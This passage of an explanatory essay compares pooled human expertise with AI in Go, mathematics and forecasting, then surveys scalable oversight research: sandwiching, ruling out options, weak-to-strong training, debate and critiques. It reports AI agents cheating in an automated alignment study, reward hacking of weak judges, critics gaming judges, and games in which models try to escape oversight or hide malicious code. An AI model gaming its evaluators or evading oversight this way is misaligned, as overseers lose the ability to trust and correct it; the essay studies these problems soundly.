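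| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without the search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training, and a larger version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11 after 40 days. The earlier versions had started with human games, but they were already superhuman because they had also learned from results. The imitation ceiling therefore applies only to systems that learn from human examples alone.

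Learning from results can pass the ceiling because it scores moves by how often they win rather than by how often experts play them. Suppose that in one position 70% of experts play move A, 30% play move B and nobody plays move C. Move A wins 50% of the time, B wins 52% and C wins 60%. A model that gives the experts' most common answer plays A, and one that routes perfectly to the better experts plays B. Training by imitation counts C as an error because no expert plays it, whereas training on results favours C once the system has tried it often enough. AlphaGo Zero's training therefore adds some randomness to its search, so that the program may try any legal move.

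AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professional Go players use, then later switched to variations that nobody had known. DeepMind (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is true of strategy, although people still had to supply the rules. No evidence was missing, because the rules determine the result of every possible game. An ideal reasoner who knew only the rules would play perfectly. People had played for thousands of years without coming close, because nobody could reason far enough ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

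Human-style play can still improve a self-taught program. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia, a chess network trained only on human games, with Leela, one trained only by self-play. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. The table shows the share of points that each player or team won against the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

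| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Both, with a strong chess program choosing between them | up to 50% |
| Both, with a program trained on game results choosing | 54% |
| Both, with a chooser that could simulate the opponent's replies | 80% |

No real player could use the last method, since it requires knowing how the opponent will respond, but it shows how much the pair could gain from choosing perfectly between them. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with much stronger versions, neither realistic chooser improved on Leela alone. The chooser that could simulate the opponent still improved on it, by following Maia in a small number of decisive positions.

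### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics resembles Go in that theorems follow from axioms mathematicians already accept. The main limits on pooled experts are the length of the reasoning and the habits of thought they share. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

Reliable checking makes search far more effective. If a model finds a valid proof in only 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. A majority vote would be useless because nearly all the attempts fail, but a checker can pick out the valid proof, so the system achieves its union score.

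First Proof's October 2026 round shows what extra effort can add to a fixed amount of knowledge. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra, the model it is built on, solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls a model many times. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The harness cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for the model alone. The gap was also two problems in the previous round, when the scores were seven and five, so it is less likely to be luck.

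These problems do not test whether AI can go beyond what people have done, because the organisers already had human solutions of at most 12 pages. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), the problems in the previous round had come up in the contributors' own research. Open problems are a better test, and AI systems solved many of them that autumn.

### New ideas or new combinations?

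On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof uses hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

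This is composition, and it fits several other cases. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a proof that ChatGPT produced for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had tried the problem began with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had tried on this type of question. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using an approach that two human mathematicians had developed, according to Scientific American.

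At least one proof in OpenAI's October release, that of the Unique Games Conjecture, may contain something newer. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the text confusing, but her first impression was that it contained a completely new construction. The proof had passed a check in Lean, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs.

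Combining known ideas can itself require an enormous search. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related result. The hypothesis is that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line, and Claude raised the proven share to at least 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. Anthropic presents the result as an extension of earlier mathematicians' ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 AI agents, according to Kakaes. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can try all known methods and persist longer than people can on unpromising routes.

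It is harder to tell how much searching produced the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarise what else the company disclosed:

- OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them.
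- About 63% of the 372 results solve the problem completely, and another 27% solve special cases.
- Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results.
- Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, far too little for thousands of agents.
- OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results.

A single agent can still try and reject many ideas in three hours, and choosing 372 successes from 4,000 problems is also a kind of search. Outsiders can compare a proof with earlier work, but without records of the failed attempts they cannot see how the model reached it. Poor citations make even that comparison difficult. In the October round of First Proof, reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions adequately credited existing work.

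### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November combined human guidance, known ideas and very long reasoning. Alpöge says he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The result was about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams estimates that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

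Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, which passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Someone reading 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to finish it. Number theorists may have had all the facts they needed for a proof, but no person or team could have written or checked this one by hand. A far shorter proof may exist, and Alpöge expects mathematicians will be able to simplify this one substantially.

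Several independent checking programs accepted the proof within a day. People still had to confirm that the statement in the code was the real Riemann hypothesis, which they did by comparing it with a version that mathematicians had already vetted.

### Questions that reasoning cannot settle

Forecasting world politics is different, because much of the evidence is missing and no amount of reasoning can supply it. The model from the first section, in which many small influences decide whether an event happens, shows how much this matters. If δ is the share of the variation that comes from influences somebody has seen, an ideal forecaster who knows all of them has an expected Brier score of

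1/4 − arcsin(δ) / 2π

with the angle in radians. The formula comes from averaging p(1 − p), the score that a forecaster expects after giving a well-founded probability p, over all the evidence that the forecaster might have seen.

| Share of the variation that somebody has seen | Best possible expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.167 |
| 75% | 0.115 |
| 80% | 0.102 |
| 90% | 0.072 |
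| 100% | 0 |

If people have seen influences that account for 75% of the variation, no method of combining their knowledge can score better than 0.115 in the long run. A system could do better only by finding new evidence. Some unseen influences are secrets, such as a leader's private plans, which better intelligence gathering might reveal. Others, such as an accident next month, have not happened yet, so they limit every forecaster, human or AI.

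AI systems have so far matched pooled human experts on questions of this kind. Both may be close to the best achievable score, or they may rely on the same news and make similar mistakes, which would leave room to improve. Nobody knows the true value of δ for real questions, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Forecasting results are also much less informative than results in Go. Suppose one forecaster gives an event its true chance of 70%, while another says 60%. The second forecaster still gets the better score 30% of the time, when the event does not happen. They would need to answer about 230 independent questions like this before the first had a 95% chance of having the better average score. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions over a whole season, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days.

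## Can a panel of specialists oversee an AI that is better than each of them?

When an AI system knows more than any one specialist, people still have to decide which of its answers to trust. Developers face the same problem during training, because many systems learn from ratings of their answers. If the raters approve a wrong answer, the system learns to give more answers like it. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge the work of AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

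A panel's pooled judgment can be better than any member's own, so a panel might be able to grade a weakly superhuman AI system. Such a system is better than any single specialist, but close enough to their level that an organised group of people can still check much of its work. For example, the earlier panel of five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, is right 83.7% of the time by majority vote, which beats an AI system that is right 80% of the time.

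The table shows what happens when this panel reviews three AI systems' answers to yes-or-no questions, assuming the panel and the AI err independently.

| AI's accuracy | AI errors that the panel disputes | Panel is right when the two disagree | AI is right when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 56% | 95% |
| 90% | 84% | 36% | 98% |
| 99% | 84% | 5% | 99.8% |

The panel disputes most of the AI's errors in all three cases, so it can be useful even when it is less accurate than the AI. But false alarms become a serious problem as the AI improves. The panel disputes 17% of the best system's answers, and 19 out of 20 of those disputes are false alarms. Overseers therefore need a way to settle disagreements. Shared errors would also make the panel less useful than it appears in the table.

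### Testing oversight before it is needed

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study oversight before AI systems overtake every expert. It needs a model that knows more than one group of people but less than another. For health questions, the first group might be ordinary internet users and the second doctors. Researchers then look for a method that lets the first group train or judge the model as well as the second group could. The doctors take no part until the end, when researchers use their judgments to check whether the method worked.

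Bowman and colleagues formalised this idea in 2022 as "sandwiching", according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers could test a panel the same way by having specialists judge a model's answers to questions that cross their fields, then comparing their verdicts with answers that became known later.

Everyday experience suggests that it is hard to combine different people's expertise. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not the business. A business owner with legal training would probably get a better contract than the two of them working together. Testing a method by whether it leads laypeople to the experts' view works badly for questions of value. If laypeople and experts disagree about abortion, laypeople who come to share the experts' view have not necessarily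 improved their judgment.

Once a system is better than every expert, nobody can check its overseers' work the way doctors can check laypeople's. If a method let laypeople oversee a model as well as doctors could, researchers would have to assume that it would also let doctors oversee a model that knows more than they do.

### Ruling out one answer at a time

A specialist who cannot answer a question may still know that one of the possible answers is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but be sure that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this partial knowledge to grade AI systems.

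The method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field:

1. For each question, choose one of the specialists at random.
2. Ask whether the correct answer is the option in that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the correct answer. If the specialist says no, record that option as ruled out.
4. On the questions with a ruled-out option, count how often the AI system chose that option.

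Suppose each question has K options and the AI is right with probability A. If the specialists make no mistakes, a correct answer never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If q is how often the AI picks the ruled-out option, then

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives

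accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

If there are four options and q is 10%, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. For every error a specialist happens to expose, two more go unnoticed on average, so the AI is wrong 30% of the time.

The formula works only if the ruled-out option is a random wrong one. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 70% and the specialists choose which option to reject. If they always reject an absurd option that the AI never chooses, q is zero and the AI appears perfect. If they always reject the tempting option that the AI chooses whenever it is wrong, q is 30% and its accuracy appears to be 10%. Choosing the specialist at random prevents both problems.

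Ruling out a wrong option gives less information than identifying the right answer. If each question has K options and the AI answers a fraction A of questions correctly, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options as known correct answers to estimate the AI's accuracy equally precisely. This is about 3.9 times as many for an AI that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time on 16-option questions.

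Yin and colleagues tried the formula on standard tests, using the answer keys to simulate perfect specialists. The table shows their accuracy estimates for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Test | Ruled-out options only | Ruled-out options plus some correct answers | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 75.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 90.6% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
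| GPQA (advanced science) | 63.7% | 65.1% | 59.5% |

The estimates were close except on GPQA, which has few questions. They were much less reliable on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries. There, the model's estimated accuracy was 11% based on ruled-out options, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and 19% based on a sample of correct answers.

The researchers also used ruled-out options as a training signal. Software designed many ways of organising calls to a language model and kept those that scored best. The designs it kept beat hand-designed systems on tests of science, mathematics and medical classification.

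Random questions are an inefficient way to check a single answer. A hospital checking a diagnosis could ask the specialist in charge of the disease the AI named. The advantage of random questions is that developers can reuse the replies to score any number of AI systems.

Real specialists also make mistakes, which the simulations left out. If specialists wrongly reject their own option 5% of the time when it is correct, an AI that is always right on four-option questions will appear to be right only 95% of the time. The method therefore cannot reliably rank systems whose error rates are close to the specialists' own.

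### Specialists as teachers

Specialists may also be able to train a system that is better than they are. Researchers study this with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model, standing in for human experts, labels examples for a stronger model to learn from. The stronger model can outperform the weaker one, possibly because it already has most of the knowledge it needs and training only has to bring it out.

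The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, a share of 0.75. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

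In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) tested whether several specialised teachers could do better than one generalist at image recognition. With a single teacher, the weaker the teacher was, the less of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own potential the student closed. Liu and Alahi then divided 1,000 kinds of object among two, four or eight teachers. When every image went to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of teachers raised their combined accuracy by more than five percentage points.

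The student was not told which teacher to follow. For each image, it used the teacher whose answer was closest to its own current answer, and it ignored labels it rated too implausible. This way of choosing teachers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from specialisation. With eight teachers, the share of the gap recovered was more than 15% higher than with the single generalist. A possible weakness is that a student that is confident but wrong may choose the teacher that makes the same mistake.

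AI systems have since found much better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving on earlier methods for a pair of small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

The copies did best when each started from a different idea. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar approaches and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the people had.

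The best method did not carry over equally well to other settings:

| Where researchers tried the best method | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat tasks, on which Claude developed it | 0.97 of the gap recovered |
| Mathematics | 0.94 |
| Coding | 0.47, about twice the human researchers' result |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No statistically significant improvement |

The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance in coding worse. The copies also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to give that answer. Another ran the code that the student was supposed to assess and used the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

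Claude could improve its methods quickly because a server scored each one against correct answers. Overseers of a superhuman system would not have those answers, so they could not easily tell a good training method from one that just gamed the score.

### When people still add accuracy

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, a person working with an AI system does worse than the better of the two would do alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis also found such pairs more likely to gain when the person starts out better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. Neither condition fits a panel reviewing the complete answers of a superior system.

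Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found a way around this problem. They asked an AI system and hundreds of online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right more often overall, but the workers did better on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict when it was confident and the workers' majority vote when it was not.

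| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of the workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, workers otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The workers did best when they saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on the others, so they showed no clear gain overall.

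After more practice, individual workers' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer improved their judgments on the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

A broader test was less successful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks, such as spotting lies or dangerous plans by AI systems. Groups of three online workers were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The workers were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so picking the better answer every time would have scored 78.0%.

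The researchers achieved none of this potential gain in practice. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best routing rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone. One reason is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, Sonnet would be more confident in the correct one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the workers' 12.7% may also have been lucky guesses, which raise any union score.

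AI help again made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing three answers suggested by Sonnet. People weren't told which suggestion was Sonnet's first choice, but they still rarely picked a correct suggestion when that choice was wrong. Having Gemini split the task into parts had a similar effect.

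Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to the different kinds of help, so their comparison is less reliable than one from a controlled experiment. But both studies suggest that a panel should record its own judgment before it sees the AI's.

### Persuasive errors and flaws between fields

Training an AI to win a panel's approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. Suppose the panel approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the AI is right on 80% of easy questions, about 5% of its approved answers are wrong. If it is right on only 10% of hard questions, 67% of its approved answers are wrong, even though the panel's approval rates for correct and wrong answers haven't changed. Training then reinforces whatever made those wrong answers convincing.

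Kenton and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. As training continued, the judge gave the model higher and higher marks, but the model's true accuracy eventually fell. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton's team could detect it only because they had the correct answers.

Adding AI judges to the panel may not solve the problem, since language models often make the same mistakes and give higher marks to models like themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded answers on which a specialised grading model had been confidently wrong. Their median verdict repeated its mistake in 82 of 83 cases, though the answer key may be wrong in a few of these. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that panels drawn from different model families also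 did worse than independent judges would have.

AI judges also do worst on the problems where people most need help. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions that used a shortcut to reach the right answer to hard science problems. The judges tended to miss the shortcuts on problems they could not have solved themselves.

A panel of specialists can also miss flaws that no member's field covers. Suppose an AI recommends a heart drug and an antibiotic for the same patient. The cardiologist approves the first and the infection specialist approves the second, but the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the heart drug, which builds up to a toxic level. Each specialist has judged their own part correctly. Voting on each premise would not help unless someone had listed the interaction as a premise.

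Specialists could review the work in pairs, but ten fields make 45 pairs, and some flaws involve three or more fields. Checking each step separately can also miss flaws. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes a problem meant to test mathematical analysis that a model solves by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the answer. Every step is correct, so a reviewer who looks only for wrong steps finds nothing, even though the solution avoids the analysis.

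### Debate and written critiques

An AI system could help a panel find flaws that the members would miss. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. In the example of the two drugs, one system could point out the interaction, and the specialists could then look it up instead of searching for every way the treatment might go wrong.

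People seem to judge better after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 non-experts, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates, or one side as a lone adviser.

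| Who judged, and what they read or heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with a lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Small group, by majority vote, with a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Small group, by weighted vote, with a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The lone adviser was no help partly because it defended the false statement half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, many people with a lone adviser made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser has a reason to bring up that evidence.

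Pooling added to the benefit of debate, but discussion among the judges did not. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Even the best method was wrong about a third of the time, which is high for a training signal. Confidence helped identify correct answers, since 75% of the people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right.

Debate was much less useful to AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion among identical models could also spread mistakes. In groups of three, a lone member with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

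In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its answer. In some trials, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

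| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

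The critic helped a judge that could solve only one problem in eight, so a large gap in problem-solving ability does not rule out useful oversight. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better at this, and the judge mostly summarised the claims without checking them. These differences may explain the results, but five pairs are too few to be sure.

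Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. So a single written critique may be enough, which would save a panel a lot of time. But critics can invent problems. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that found more errors in code than individual people did. But people working with it did no better overall than the AI alone.

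Critics can also help during training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

| How the model learned | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between learning from the weak judge alone and learning from correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not lose much accuracy if they train past that point.

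The critic soon learned to game the judge as well. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

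### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer on a general rating scale like the one used in chess. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead would score about 91%.

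| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret enemy in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These figures account for overseeing the strong system in stages, with each model supervising a slightly better one. Success rates fell further when the system was stronger. The games are simplified and the models are now old, so the differences between the games are more informative than the exact percentages. Debate did best partly because stronger debaters faced equally strong opponents, so they were no better at misleading the judge.

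No single rating captures the gap that matters for a panel, because each method depends on a different ability.

| Method | When it is likely to fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority vote overrules the AI | As soon as the AI is more accurate than the panel, if their errors are independent | Probability calculation |
| Specialists rule out options | When the AI's error rate approaches the specialists' own | Calculation; Yin and colleagues simulated perfect specialists |
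| Weaker teachers train a stronger model | Gradually, as the gap widens | Image tests by Liu and Alahi; mixed results when Anthropic tried its best method elsewhere |
| People judge the cases where the AI is unsure | When people are no better than the AI even on those cases, or its confidence does not reveal its errors | One success by Jain and colleagues; little or no gain in tests by Shi and colleagues |
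| Debate or a written critique | When the judge cannot check the critic's claims, or learns nothing new from them | Five pairs of models tested by Elasky and colleagues |

Critiques seem the most promising way to oversee a system that is far more capable than the panel, because checking a specific claim can be much easier than solving the whole problem. They work best when the critic can point to decisive evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail. There may be no such evidence for a forecast or a treatment plan, and the panel then has to judge the arguments itself.

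The human judges in these experiments were online participants rather than specialists. Specialists should be better at checking claims in their own fields, but they may share mistakes that laypeople do not make. A direct test would be to give a panel of specialists from several fields problems on which the AI beats every member, then compare the panel's verdicts with answers hidden from the panel.
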